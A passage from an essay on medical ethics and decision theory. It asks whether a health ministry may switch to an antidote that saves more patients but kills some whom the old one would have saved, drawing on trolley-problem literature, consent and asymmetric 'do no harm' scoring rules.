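But a real hospital, unlike the bystander, does not have to inject everybody. Once doctors know whom the new antidote would poison, they can withhold it from those 600 patients, the 500 and the 100 who would die with either drug. If the old antidote is no longer available, the 600 die from the venom, but nobody has poisoned them, and the hospital has still saved the other 3,600. The 500 can complain that the ministry stocked the wrong drug for them, but that is the complaint of Foot's patients who miss out on a scarce medicine, not of someone whom a doctor has killed. So the constraint gives the minister no reason to return to the old antidote or to avoid the test. If the hospital has kept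 even a small stock of the old antidote, the test results will let it save some of the 500.

The bystander cannot do anything like this, because the trolley stops only if the suitcase falls. Kowalczyk's problem does apply to measures that reach everyone at once, such as a drug in a town's water supply that cures most people and kills a few. Suppose officials add the drug to the reservoir and then, before opening the valves, learn the names of those few. If the officials cannot keep the water from those people, the middle view implies that the officials should drain the reservoir.

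### Killing as a means or as a side effect

The person on the footbridge dies as a means, because the falling suitcase saves the others, whereas the poisoned patients' deaths are a side effect that helps no one else.

This matters little to the patients' own chances. Kowalczyk thinks being killed as a means seems no worse for the victim than being killed as a side effect. Thomson thinks the manner of death can matter, because a person who dies after a long illness has time to settle their affairs, while someone whom surgeons seize for organs does not. But she doubts that it matters enough to explain the difference between the surgeon and the passer-by, and a snakebite leaves little time anyway. So the argument that everyone would want the lever pushed applies equally to the antidote.

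The constraint does change in strength once people know who the victim is. Many people who would never drop a known person from a bridge would turn a trolley towards one. If the rusty lever in Case One diverted a trolley instead, they would have no reason to stop at one o'clock, and the middle view's verdict would not reverse. Foot's example of the lethal fumes shows that harming someone as a side effect is not always permissible, but using the antidote is easier to defend than making the gas.

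The blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, tests the distinction with a medical case in *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* (2026), a popular defence of Kowalczyk's article. A doctor has ten patients in a coma. Nine have a fatal disease and one does not, but nobody knows which one is healthy. A medicine would cure the nine and kill the tenth. Adelstein thinks the doctor should obviously give it to all ten, and asks how someone who would not push in Opaque Footbridge can agree. That person cannot appeal only to the fact that the medicine improves everyone's chances, since the lever did too, but they can reply that the tenth patient's death is only a side effect.

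Adelstein then imagines a train about to dump toxic sludge on five people. A bystander can push a sixth person off a bridge so that the sludge lands only on that person, who dies painlessly. Or the bystander can let the sludge land on the five, wait until everyone has forgotten who was hit, and give all six a medicine that cures the five and kills the sixth painfully. If only killing as a means is wrong, the bystander may use the medicine but not push, although the same person dies either way and would prefer the push. Anyone who relies on the distinction must accept this awkward result. It does not make the switch harder to defend, because the ministry would be doing what the doctor in the first example does, for patients who all need treatment.

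### What defenders of constraints can reply

Adelstein doubts that defenders of constraints have any plausible reply, but commenters on the forum LessWrong offered several. One commenter denied that pushing is better for everyone in expectation, because it is not better for "the one in the suitcase you're going to push", and the bystander knows that this person exists.

*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* makes that reply more rigorous by arguing that people's prospects can depend on how we pick them out. If the bystander pushes, the risk of death falls from two in three to one in three for someone picked out by the name "A", but rises from zero to certainty for someone picked out as "the person on the bridge". These may be the same person. So whether an option is better for everyone depends on which list of names or descriptions we use, and the ex ante Pareto principle is not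 well defined as it stands. Kowalczyk replies that the principle can be restated in terms of objective chances instead of what people know. It would then still favour pushing in a version of the footbridge case where a truly random process shuffles the suitcases after the decision.

The restated principle favours the seven-chamber gun, at least before the cylinder spins. It does not support switching to the new antidote, because a patient's genes already determine whether it will kill them. A defender of constraints can therefore say, as Steuwer does about the Californian with the predisposition, that the switch was never in the interest of "the patients with the gene". The ministry would then have to justify the switch by the number of lives it saves and by the fact that it is treating the people it harms.

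Another LessWrong reader defended constraints as commitments that help people cooperate and trust one another. Adelstein answered that this is a form of consequentialism, the view that only results matter, and that he agrees with it. He is right that the defence is consequentialist, but it still applies to hospitals. Patients might stay away if they thought a doctor could knowingly give them a lethal drug for the general good, and a ministry should also count any deaths that result.

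Several readers objected that no one ever knows as much as the bystander does. The objection is weak in medicine, where a large trial can show that one drug kills fewer people than another without showing whom it kills. A commenter on Adelstein's site was untroubled by the argument because they thought constraints sometimes make people worse off in expectation. That is a consistent answer to Opaque Footbridge, but it does not deal with Case One. There, neither the bystander who starts pushing and then stops nor the one who walks away kills anyone as a means, so the extra trauma does nothing to uphold the constraint.

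Hare raises a further objection to the middle view, and Adelstein repeats it. Suppose the suitcase on the bridge has a crack, and the bystander can see a red ear through it. It seems absurd that pushing would become wrong once a certain amount of the person's head was visible. The middle view can avoid this objection if it makes the wrongness of pushing depend on whether anyone's chances have become worse, and not on how well the bystander knows the victim. Seeing an ear changes nobody's chances unless someone can tell whose it is.

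That answer makes the exception narrow in practice. In the earlier example, the switch cuts the risk of death from about 86% to 29% for the 700 patients with breathing trouble, but raises it from about 3% to 11% for the other 3,500. The switch is therefore not better for everyone, even though nobody knows which patients it would kill. A minister who says that it improves every patient's chances has to check this for every group that doctors can tell apart.

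## Whether a switch takes away people's control over their own lives

A patient may accept that a new antidote improves everyone's chances and still object to officials making such choices for other people. Gelman and Mikhaeil offer this as a reason to keep the old treatment, saying a switch would reduce people's control over their own lives, but they don't explain what kind of control they mean. It could be authority over one's own body, freedom from unwanted intervention, the ability to manage one's own risks, or protection from officials who trade some lives for others.

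A switch can only take away control that patients had before. The untested snakebite patients had very little. The doctors gave everybody the old antidote, and whether it worked depended on a gene that nobody knew about. The 500 patients whom the switch would harm would survive on the old antidote by luck, not because of anything they had chosen.

Gelman and Mikhaeil think the argument does not apply to the guns, because changing guns harms no identifiable patient. But a person can lose control without being an identifiable victim. Suppose a player has picked up the six-chamber gun, and someone takes it away and hands over the seven-chamber one. The player's chances have improved and nobody can say who will die as a result, yet someone has overridden the player's choice. Conversely, the 500 can be identifiable victims without losing any control.

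### A say over one's own body

Warren Quinn defended constraints on harming people by appealing to their authority over their own bodies. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he considers a person trapped on a road that rescuers need to drive along. If the rescuers may run him over whenever others stand to gain more than he stands to lose, he will sometimes be safe because too few people need rescuing, but never because of his own wishes. His body will then seem "to belong to the human community". Quinn concludes that something is a person's own only if that person's say over it can override the greater needs of others. Burri (2014), in *A Rights-Based Perspective on Permissible Harm*, likewise holds that each person should have the primary say over what others may do to her.

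Having a say over what happens to oneself includes being able to agree to harm. If it were wrong to harm someone even when he asked for it, he would be protected but would have no authority over the matter. The right must therefore be against harm that the person does not want.

The philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder objected that Quinn had not shown why this right should take priority. She argued that one could just as well give priority to rights over the upper half of the body and settle what happens to the lower half by everyone's needs. In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II*, Woollard agrees that the argument has this gap and fills it with her view that a body belongs to someone only if that person is protected from imposition.

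Woollard applies this to patients near the end of life. On this view, authority over one's body is mainly a power to refuse. Treating patients against their wishes and interests is a harmful imposition on their bodies, so doctors must stop when a patient who can still make decisions asks them to. But doctors who decline a request for a lethal injection impose nothing on the patient, so the same principle does not oblige them to give it.

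Changing the antidote does not change how much control patients have over their own lives. A snakebite patient could refuse the old antidote and can refuse the new one, though refusing either means dying of the venom. To be protected from the switch, the 500 would need a right to demand the old antidote, and the 600 whom the switch would save would need a right to demand the new one. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a similar point with the example of Susan, who wishes to marry Paul although he does not wish to marry her. Morality cannot give priority to every wish when wishes conflict, and a hospital that can stock only one antidote cannot give priority to both groups.

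Quinn's argument has more force if the new antidote is poisonous, because the injection itself destroys the patient's body. The argument clearly rules out injecting people who object, or putting the drug into a town's water, but it would also rule out putting the old antidote into the water. It counts against forcing either drug on people, not against changing the drug that doctors offer them.

### A right to be left alone

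In *Ignorance, Beneficence, and Rights*, Setiya (2020) discusses Opaque Footbridge, where dropping an unknown person's suitcase would halve everyone's risk of death. He thinks that the bystander may push the lever but may also refuse. Because people have a right to be free of unwanted intervention, it is permissible to hold back even when stepping in is in everybody's interest. As Kowalczyk explains the view, a person's interest in survival is hard to balance against the value of that person's autonomy, since neither reason is stronger and they are not equally strong.

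Setiya argues that if the bystander had a duty to push without knowing who was on the bridge, he would also have a duty to push when he did know. Since that would be wrong, he has no duty to push in the first case either. On this view, learning who is on the bridge changes pushing from optional to wrong. Setiya holds that it can be rational to respond more strongly to the particular facts that give us reasons than to the fact that such reasons exist. He thinks that in matters of killing and letting die, those reasons depend on personal acquaintance.

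The right is easiest to recognise when someone has firm wishes. Giving a committed Jehovah's Witness a risky but life-saving blood transfusion can seem wrong, even if it affects nobody else and improves the patient's chances. Kowalczyk replies that losing autonomy is itself a harm. If the loss is large, the transfusion is presumably no better for the Witness overall, so the ex ante Pareto principle does not recommend it. If the loss is small, the doctor should give the transfusion.

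That reply lets us estimate roughly how much control would have to matter. Pushing the lever in Opaque Footbridge raises each person's chance of survival by one in three, so only a very serious loss of control could outweigh it. The antidote switch raises each patient's chance by only one in 42, so a much smaller loss could outweigh it. At $5 million for a statistical life, the figure in Banzhaf's illustration, patients would have to value the control they lost at about $119,000 each for the loss to cancel the gain. Someone with strong convictions might well value it that highly, but few people would pay so much to have one hospital drug chosen for them instead of another.

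Kowalczyk also doubts that autonomy explains the footbridge case at all, because the bystander's choice would seem no different if the people in the suitcases were children too young to be autonomous. *The Duty Against Paternalism* suggests a possible answer. It argues that young children can be free without being autonomous, and that their choices deserve protection even when they are defective. This may help with a ten-year-old who refuses an injection, but not with a baby, who has made no choice about the lever.

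Patients in a coma raise a related problem because they have values and may have expressed wishes, but cannot speak for themselves. In *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*, a doctor has a medicine that would cure nine such patients and kill an unidentified tenth. Setiya's reasoning seems to permit the doctor to withhold the medicine out of respect for the autonomy of people who would almost certainly have asked for it. But respect for autonomy seems to favor giving it to them. The doctor should look for evidence of what each patient wanted, such as a card refusing transfusions, and treat the others.

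Setiya's view is stronger on Kowalczyk's remaining example, in which the people in the suitcases are friends and family. Kowalczyk thinks this would make no difference, whereas Setiya says paternalism, or interfering with people for their own good, is easier to justify towards a relative or close friend. Most people accept more interference from a sister than from a stranger, partly because a sister knows what they care about. A health ministry doesn't know its patients personally, so if Setiya is right, it has more reason than a relative to be careful about interfering.

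But keeping the old antidote would not leave the snakebite patients alone, because it too is an injection that somebody else chose. A right to be free of unwanted intervention would give the ministry a reason not to switch only if the old policy were doing nothing, as when a government considers vaccinating healthy people who have not asked for it. Even then, Setiya's argument would show only that the government may hold back, not that it must.

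### Managing one's own risks

Gelman and Mikhaeil observe that people can be more comfortable with risks they feel they can control, and may resist a clear improvement if it seems to reduce their power or status. Experiments can test how far such feelings distort people's judgment about risk. Even if these feelings do distort judgment, some people really can control a risk, and a switch can take that control away.

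Suppose that the old antidote always works if patients reach the hospital within an hour, and never works after that. Of the 4,200 people bitten, 700 arrive too late and die. The new antidote works no matter when patients arrive, except in the one-seventh who have a certain gene. It saves 600 of the latecomers but fails 500 of the people who arrive in time. The numbers are the same as in the original example, but the old risk is now partly under people's control. A farmer who carries a telephone and keeps a car ready has almost no chance of dying with the old antidote, but with the new one his risk is one in seven however careful he is.

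The farmer has a better complaint than anyone in the original example, and the ministry should take it seriously. Part of it is that his chances are worse, which the ministry can discover by comparing early and late arrivals. But he may also say that his safety used to depend on his own effort and now depends on a gene. That is a loss even to a farmer whose risk stays the same. Suppose he is careful enough to arrive in time only six times out of seven. His risk is one in seven with either antidote, but with the old one he could reduce it by trying harder.

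But the ministry must also consider why the 700 were late. If they were careless, the old antidote rewarded people for being careful. If they lived three hours from a hospital or could not afford a car, the old antidote gave control to people who were already better off, and the switch gives everyone the same chance. Until the ministry knows who had control, the value of control is no reason to keep the old antidote.

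Driverless cars take away control in the literal sense. Waymo, a driverless taxi company, reports that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If a government therefore banned human driving, some people would be injured in crashes they would have avoided by driving themselves. Careful drivers could fairly object that they would gain less safety than the average suggests, because that average includes tired and drunk drivers. Pedestrians and passengers would have no such objection, since they never had control of the car. People who book a driverless taxi today choose not to drive, but a ban would take away that choice.

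### Officials who trade lives

The phrase "social engineering" also suggests distrust of people who treat a population as a total to be improved. In *The Application Matters*, Mikhaeil quotes a report on gallstone operations that four mathematicians, including Poisson, wrote for the Academy of Sciences in 1835. They held that the first rule in statistics is "to lose sight of the man taken in isolation". Officials who follow that rule may overlook people they ought to consider, as RAND's bombing analysts overlooked the aircrews.

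Someone with this worry can think a particular switch is a good idea and still want a general rule against trading lives. Gelman and Mikhaeil suggest that a do-no-harm principle might be valuable enough to justify some objectively bad decisions. They compare it with "a government of laws, not of men", which enforces some unjust decisions for the sake of consistency. A LessWrong reader of *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* similarly defends constraints as a safeguard against motivated reasoning, finding arguments for what one already wants to believe.

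Motivated reasoning is a serious danger when a choice is as close as the snakebite one. Suppose the new antidote is cheaper, and researchers give each drug to 420 patients in a trial. If 70 die on the old drug and 60 on the new one, the death rates are exactly one in six and one in seven. But if the two drugs were equally good, the new one would still come out ahead by at least this much, by chance, in nearly one trial in five. An official who wants to save money could easily treat this result as proof that the new drug is better.

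Officials can be just as biased towards the old antidote, perhaps because its maker employs many local people. Patients had no more control over buying the old antidote than they would have over replacing it. Distrust of officials is therefore a reason for safeguards on both decisions, such as publishing the trial data, letting outside statisticians check them, and announcing in advance how strong the evidence for a change must be. It could also justify a somewhat higher standard for changing than for staying, if hasty changes have done more damage than slow ones.

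Concern for people's control over their own lives does not justify a rule against every switch that harms somebody. Few new drugs cure everyone whom the old drug cured, so a ministry that followed this rule would hardly ever replace a drug. Patients who distrust officials have little reason to want them to keep a worse drug indefinitely.

### What patients can agree to

If the worry is that officials decide for patients, the obvious remedy is to ask the patients. Hare appeals to consent in his argument for dropping the suitcase. In his version, six people are in suitcases, one on the bridge and five on the track, and none of them knows which suitcase they are in. He supposes that the bystander could telephone all of them. Dropping the suitcase would cut each person's risk of death from five in six to one in six, so everyone would agree to it, including the person on the bridge.

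In *Informed Consent and the Suitcase Trolley Problem*, Pleasant replies that this consent is not informed. The bystander could instead speak through the side of the suitcase on the bridge, so that only the person inside could hear. Suppose the suitcase muffles the answer and the bystander still can't tell who it is. The person inside now knows that they are the one who would fall, and will probably refuse. Pleasant thinks that people who ask for consent must choose the method that gives the other person the most information. Someone asked by telephone doesn't learn the most important fact, whether they are the one who would fall, even though the bystander says nothing false.

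Pleasant supports this with a medical example. Five patients will die within a year unless they have an operation. The operation always succeeds, except in patients with a certain genetic disorder, who have a 75% chance of success. One of the five has the disorder, and the doctor has forgotten which. All five have said they will accept the operation only if its chance of success is at least 95%. The doctor tells them that one of them has the disorder, each works out that the average chance is 95%, and all agree. But the doctor could have looked up the records, and the patient with the disorder would then have learned the true figure and could have refused.

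By the same reasoning, a snakebite hospital that has a usable test but doesn't use it does not get informed consent. It could give each patient a sealed result and ask whether they consent, without learning who has which gene. Where no test exists, the doctor cannot speak separately to the patients with the gene. Pleasant accepts that consent given in ignorance is then informed, because nobody has withheld information they could have provided. An untested patient who agrees to the new antidote has then exercised as much control as anyone could offer.

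Pleasant goes too far in one respect. If Ben agrees to do Alice a favour after telling her that he does not want to hear some relevant fact, Pleasant says that his consent is not informed. That may be true, but his consent can still be valid. Some people would rather not know what genes they carry, and a doctor who forced the results on them to make their consent fully informed would take away one of the few choices they had.

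The theory also gives odd results when the people affected are unconscious. If everyone in the suitcases is unconscious, Pleasant wants the bystander to imagine each of them knowing that they are on the bridge. The bystander should push if they would all still agree and should not push if they would all refuse. Pleasant leaves open what to do if only some would agree. In the hospital, this means that a conscious, untested patient may consent to the new antidote, but an unconscious patient in the same position may not receive it, because any patient who wanted to survive and knew they had the wrong gene would refuse. Many snakebite patients might arrive unconscious, and it is hard to see why they should have to take the drug that kills more people.

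A further difficulty arises when we ask whether fully informed patients would agree to each antidote. The 500 would refuse the new one and the 600 would refuse the old one. If a public policy required everyone's informed agreement, the ministry could use neither, and all 4,200 patients would die. In the footbridge case, Pleasant avoids this problem by counting only the consent of the person whom the bystander would kill. That approach works when the new antidote poisons some people and the old one is merely useless to some. When both are merely useless to some, the ministry kills nobody, and no particular group's refusal should decide the matter.

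A vote would not have this problem, but how people voted would depend on what they knew. Untested patients who cared only about surviving would all vote to switch. If everyone knew their genes and voted in their own interest, 600 would vote to switch and 500 would vote against, while the other 3,100 would have nothing at stake. The switch would win both times, but in the second vote the 500 would be outvoted without having agreed to it.

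### Offering both treatments

A hospital that can keep both antidotes does not have to choose for its patients. Mikhaeil argues that patients must take part in weighing benefits and risks, because the right choice depends on their values. He quotes the bioethicist Edmund Pellegrino's warning to doctors not to "confuse technical with moral authority". Statisticians can estimate how many people a drug will kill, but that does not entitle them to decide how a particular patient should feel about the risk.

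Everyone in the snakebite example wants only to survive, so the example doesn't show how much values can matter. Suppose the new antidote leaves survivors with permanently weak hands. A violinist might accept a one-in-six risk of death to avoid that, while a retired teacher might prefer the better odds of survival. Neither would be making a mistake. A ministry that imposed the new antidote on both would take away a choice that mattered to the violinist, and imposing the old one would do the same to the teacher.

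Offering a choice can lead to more deaths when patients choose badly by their own standards. Suppose the antidotes differ only in their death rates, and a quarter of the 4,200 patients choose the old one out of habit. On average, 175 of those 1,050 patients will die, along with 450 of the 3,150 who choose the new one. That is 625 deaths, 25 more than if everyone had taken the new antidote. A hospital can reduce the number of deaths by explaining the figures clearly and recommending the new antidote, without forcing anybody to take it.

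Offering a choice can also save lives when patients know something their doctors do not. In Mueller and Pearl's example, none of the men who avoided the drug would have survived if they had taken it. When the men chose for themselves, 70% survived, whereas 49% would have survived if all of them had taken the drug.

Mikhaeil concludes more broadly that statisticians should perhaps not try to optimise treatment decisions at all, but should estimate risks more accurately and help reduce inequalities in access to care. This suits a doctor and a patient choosing between available drugs. It does not settle which drugs should be available, which a ministry has to decide before any patient arrives, and often for people who will be too ill to discuss it.

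If the ministry can afford only one antidote, it can still limit how much control it takes away from people. It can let patients refuse treatment, consult the public before it decides, and announce the change early. It can also stop buying the old antidote without banning it. A farmer whose own paid genetic test shows that only the old antidote will work for him could then buy a dose and keep it at home. If the ministry banned the old antidote, it would take away a protection that he had chosen and could use, and he could reasonably complain of losing control over his own life.

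## Weighing deaths caused against deaths prevented

A health minister may believe that a death caused by the switch matters more than a death it prevents, but not know how much more. Some statisticians have proposed putting a number on the difference with an *asymmetric utility*, a scoring rule that gives a death caused by a treatment more weight than a death prevented. *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, 2022) begins with Thomson's trolley driver and then offers such a rule as a mathematical version of "first, do no harm". Christy and Kowalski use one for small trials because they think giving patients an unsafe drug is worse than withholding one that works.

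### An old maxim of uncertain origin

The maxim "first, do no harm" does not appear in the Hippocratic Oath, though many people believe that it comes from there. In *The Application Matters*, Mikhaeil follows a 2005 article by Cedric Smith, who traced the maxim to the seventeenth-century English physician Thomas Sydenham. Longo and Armitage (2025), in *Primum succurrere; first hasten to help*, suggest that it may have spread by word of mouth from the teaching of Auguste François Chomel, an early nineteenth-century Parisian pathologist. An 1874 journal note, *Medical Maxims*, credits Chomel with the view that a physician's aim is "first, not to do harm; and second, to try to do good".

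The closest passage to "first, do no harm" in the ancient Hippocratic writings is in *Epidemics I*, which tells doctors "to help, or at least to do no harm". It puts helping first and treats avoiding harm as the minimum.

Longo and Armitage think the warning to do no harm was reasonable in an age when many treatments left patients worse off. They add that only a doctor who does nothing can be sure of doing no harm. The American physician Louis Lasagna, whom Mikhaeil quotes, also objected that a doctor who obeyed the maxim literally would have to deny important treatment to everyone. He asked doctors to balance possible gains against possible harms.

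This history does not establish how much weight to give deaths caused relative to deaths prevented. Chomel's version gives priority to avoiding harm, and a strict reader could take it to forbid any treatment that might harm anyone. The version in *Epidemics I* sets no such priority. Anyone who turns the maxim into a scoring rule has to choose the weight and defend it on other grounds. Mikhaeil doubts that the maxim has anything to do with scoring. He reads it as a doctor's commitment to respect each patient, which does not limit the search for the best treatment.

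### Counting a death caused as twice as bad

Christy and Kowalski's rule adds half a point for each patient whom a new treatment would save and subtracts one point for each patient it would kill. Patients who would live or die regardless count for nothing. Gelman and Mikhaeil apply this rule to their own example. If the two genetic conditions occur independently, the new antidote would save 600 of the 4,200 snakebite patients and kill 500 who would have lived. The switch scores 300 − 500 = −200 points in total. Per patient, that is

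0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21.

The score is negative, so a ministry that followed the rule would keep the old antidote and accept 100 more deaths.

Only the ratio between the two numbers matters, so Mikhaeil's blog post reaches the same verdict using +1 and −2. This ratio can be called the *weight* on a death caused, meaning the number of deaths prevented that would balance it. Christy and Kowalski's weight is 2. The switch saves 600 people and harms 500, so it breaks even at a weight of 600/500, or 1.2.

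In one illustration, Ben-Michael and colleagues set the gain at 0.8 and the loss at 1, which gives a weight of 1.25. The switch then scores 480 − 500 = −20, and the ministry would narrowly reject it. At a weight of 1.15 the ministry would accept it. It is hard to imagine an argument precise enough to favour 1.25 over 1.15, yet 100 lives depend on the choice.

### The weight and the number harmed

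The figure of 500 rests on the assumption of independence. A trial shows only that the switch harms some number H between 0 and 600 and saves 100 + H. With a weight w, the switch passes if 100 + H > w × H, that is, if H < 100/(w − 1).

| Weight on a death caused | The ministry rejects the switch if it harms more than |
|---|---|
| **1.1** | It never rejects the switch |
| **1.2** | 500 patients |
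| **1.5** | 200 patients |
| **2** | 100 patients |
| **3** | 50 patients |
| **11** | 10 patients |

At any weight below 7/6, or about 1.17, the switch passes even if it harms 600 people, so the ministry does not need to know H. Above that, the result depends on H, which the trial cannot measure. With a weight of 2, the ministry would have to know whether the switch harms more than 100 of its 4,200 patients.

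Information about patients can settle some of these cases. If the trial reports deaths separately for patients with and without breathing trouble, as in the earlier example, the ministry learns that H is between 300 and 500. The switch then passes at every weight below 1.2 and fails at every weight above 4/3, so only ministries with weights between those figures remain in doubt.

Christy and Kowalski directly estimate the number harmed in a real trial of high-dose vitamin C for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Nine of the 14 patients who did not receive the vitamin died, compared with 2 of the 14 who did. These results are most probable if vitamin C would save 21 of the 28 patients and kill the other 7. Under their rule the treatment scores 10.5 − 7 = 3.5, so doctors should have given it to everyone.

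The estimate of 7 killed is weak, however. If it were true, the trial would have produced exactly these results 15.3% of the time, but the figure is nearly as high, 12.9%, if vitamin C saved 14 people and killed nobody. Christy and Kowalski also average over all the possible combinations, treating each as equally likely before seeing the data, which gives about 15 saved and 2.5 killed. The break-even weight is 3 on the first estimate and about 6 on the second, so a doctor with a weight of 4 would withhold the vitamin on the first and give it on the second. Ten larger trials have since given mixed results.

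Kowalski had earlier estimated, in *A Model of a Randomized Experiment with an Application to the PROWESS Clinical Trial* (2019), that another sepsis drug killed two participants for every three it saved. The break-even weight is then 1.5, so a weight of 2 rules the drug out. The estimate comes from a statistical model because nobody could identify the participants whom the drug killed. The maker eventually withdrew the drug, sold as Xigris, because it had failed to show a survival benefit. Any debate among doctors about the right weight would have assumed a net benefit that may not have existed.

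### Being cautious when the number is unknown

Ben-Michael and colleagues suggest that a decision-maker who cannot estimate H should plan for the worst case. They define the worst case relative to another policy, and the choice of that policy matters a great deal. Suppose a ministry uses a weight of 2 and 700 patients die with the old antidote.

| The ministry wants to avoid doing much worse than it would by | It switches only if deaths with the new antidote are at most |
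|---|---|
| **Keeping the old antidote** | 350 |
| **Choosing with full knowledge of H** | 466 |
| **Switching** | 699 |

The figure of 350 comes from assuming that everyone who dies with the new antidote would have lived with the old one. The switch then saves all 700 people who would have died with the old antidote, and it passes only if they outnumber the people it harms by two to one.

The figure of 466 comes from comparing two possible regrets. If the ministry switches to the antidote that kills 600, it could be as much as 2 × 600 − 700 = 500 points worse off than if it had kept the old one. If it keeps the old antidote, it could miss a gain of at most 100 points, if the switch would have harmed nobody. The ministry therefore keeps the old antidote. Christy and Kowalski compare their own methods with a cautious rule in the style of Ben-Michael and colleagues, which requires the gain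 in survival to exceed half the greatest possible harm and gives the same limit of 466.

A ministry that compares its choice with switching will switch, because by that standard it could lose 100 points by keeping the old antidote and none by switching.

The new antidote, with its 600 deaths, fails by the first two standards and passes by the third. Sarvet and Stensrud object that having to choose a standard gives researchers discretion that an analyst who only compares survival rates does not have. Ben-Michael and colleagues found the same sensitivity in real data on right heart catheterisation, an invasive diagnostic procedure. The patients for whom their method recommended it varied substantially with the weight and the comparison policy.

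### The two guns again

The two guns have the same fractions as the antidotes, so the score is again −1/21, and under the rule the player should keep the six-chamber gun rather than switch to the seven-chamber one. Yet someone who had to play every day would last six days on average with the first gun and seven with the second.

The score goes wrong because it depends on what the other gun would have done. Suppose a machine controls both guns and draws one random number between 0 and 1. It fires the six-chamber gun if the number is below 1/6 and the seven-chamber gun if the number is below 1/7. Anyone the seven-chamber gun kills would also have been killed by the six-chamber gun, so the change harms nobody and scores 0.5 × 1/42 = +1/84. The player's chances of survival with each gun are the same as before, but the rule now favours the change, even though a player holding one gun has no reason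 to care how the other is wired.

Gelman and Mikhaeil's repair is to average over chance first and apply the asymmetric rule afterwards. Each gun has one value, the player's chance of surviving it, which is 5/6 for the old gun and 6/7 for the new one. (Their text prints the first figure as 1/6 in one place, which is a slip.) The change raises the player's chance by 1/42, and since gains count for half, the score is

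0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = +1/84.

This is the same as the score for the wired guns, because averaging first removes the imaginary players whom the change would kill.

The repair does not change the verdict on the antidotes. A patient's gene already determines whether each antidote will work, so there is no randomness to average over and the score stays at −1/21. Gelman and Mikhaeil regard this as an advantage, since people can apply "do no harm" to patients without having to apply it to the guns.

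A ministry would often not know which calculation to use. In the earlier case, half of the 4,200 patients survive with either antidote, and each of the others has a one-in-three chance of dying with the old one and a two-in-seven chance with the new one. If these are real chances, the switch lowers the risk for every vulnerable patient and harms nobody on Gelman and Mikhaeil's method, so it passes whatever weight the ministry gives to deaths caused. If instead undiscovered genes settle each death in advance, in the same proportions, the switch harms 400 patients and saves 500, and a ministry that gives deaths caused a weight of 2 would reject it. The trial's death rates would be the same either way, so the ministry could not use them to tell which case it faced.

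### Whether the rule is consistent

Gelman and Mikhaeil object more generally that scores based on what might have happened violate the classical theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. They illustrate this with two lotteries that each give a 60% chance of winning $100. The first is a single draw. The second starts with a coin toss, and the player wins $100 on heads and gets a ticket with a 20% chance of $100 on tails. Someone who dislikes uncertainty and marks down every uncertain prospect by a tenth will score the first lottery 0.54 and the second 0.531, because the second has two uncertain stages.

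The classical theory rests on four axioms. A rational person can compare any two options, and does not prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Mixing both options with the same third option does not reverse a preference, and very small changes in probability do not overturn a strict one. Koch and colleagues reply that whether a scoring rule satisfies these axioms depends on how one describes the outcomes. An asymmetric rule can violate them if the only outcomes are "the patient lives" and "the patient dies". Koch and colleagues prove that the rule satisfies all four if an outcome also includes the treatment given and what would have happened under the other one. Dying from the new antidote when the old one would have worked is then a different outcome from dying when neither would have worked. A person who counts only deaths also assumes that what would have happened otherwise is irrelevant.

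Koch and colleagues have proved that a ministry can weigh deaths unequally without contradicting itself. This answers the charge of irrationality, but the ministry still needs a reason to adopt the rule. Someone who thinks deaths on Tuesdays are twice as bad as other deaths could satisfy the same axioms by including the day of the week in each outcome.

They offer the bail decision as a case where the unequal weights seem right. But bail also burdens people whose later conduct it does not change. An ordinary rule can count this burden as a harm of bail itself, but the asymmetric rule leaves it out. Bail prevents one arrest on balance for every 42 people on whom the judge imposes it, so a judge who thinks burdening 42 people is worse than one new arrest should release them without bail.

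Koch and colleagues also argue that people care about what might have been. In a well-known experiment, most people preferred $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but most also preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. No pair of fixed values for the two sums explains both choices, because 20% is to 25% as 80% is to 100%. A score that includes regret at missing the better prize can explain them. But the people in the experiment chose for themselves and would feel the regret, whereas a ministry would be accepting other people's deaths to avoid regret.

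### Objections to the repair

Koch and colleagues think that averaging over chance first creates problems of its own. The original rule gives scores only for people who are certain to live or die under each treatment. To apply it to chances, one needs a formula, and more than one formula agrees with the original scores. Gelman and Mikhaeil subtract one chance of survival from the other and get a positive number for the guns. One could instead take half the chance of dying by the old gun times the chance of surviving the new one, and subtract the chance of surviving the old gun times the chance of dying by the new one:

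0.5 × 1/6 × 6/7 − 5/6 × 1/7 = −1/21.

With this formula, a player who follows the repaired rule would again keep the six-chamber gun. But Gelman and Mikhaeil reasonably reply that multiplying the chances in this way amounts to imagining that both guns fire independently, which is the step the repair was meant to remove.

Koch and colleagues add that the repaired rule always favours the gun with the better survival rate, so it no longer gives harm any special weight. This is correct when everyone faces the same chances, but not when patients differ, as in Gelman and Mikhaeil's example of headaches. Suppose 50 of 100 patients have migraines and the rest have other headaches. The old drug cures no migraines and 80% of other headaches, while the new one cures 40% of migraines and 50% of other headaches. The old drug therefore cures 40 patients and the new one 45. If gains count half as much as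 losses, the new drug scores 10 points for the 20 extra migraines it cures and loses 15 points for the 15 other headaches it no longer cures. The repaired rule favours the old drug because patients with other headaches, a recognisable group, do worse on the new one.

Their last objection is that the repaired rule breaks the axiom about mixing. In the version they analyse, a new treatment scores zero whenever it lowers the average chance of survival, no matter how much. A doctor who must use the new treatment would then be indifferent between a population in which it kills everyone and one in which it kills 60% and saves 40%. This would be a serious fault, but it depends on how they have written the score. Gelman and Mikhaeil intend the score to measure how far the chance of survival falls, which gives the first population −1 and the second −0.2.

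### Three treatments for tuberculosis

Sawant and Stensrud raise a different problem, which arises when there are more than two treatments and outcomes other than life and death. In their hypothetical example, patients have latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made them ill. The table ranks the six possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 6 (best).

| Treatment | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
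|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1/6 die (1) | 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
| **Strong antibiotics** | 1/2 develop tuberculosis that resists strong antibiotics (2) | 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
| **Weak antibiotics** | 5/6 develop tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics (3) | 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

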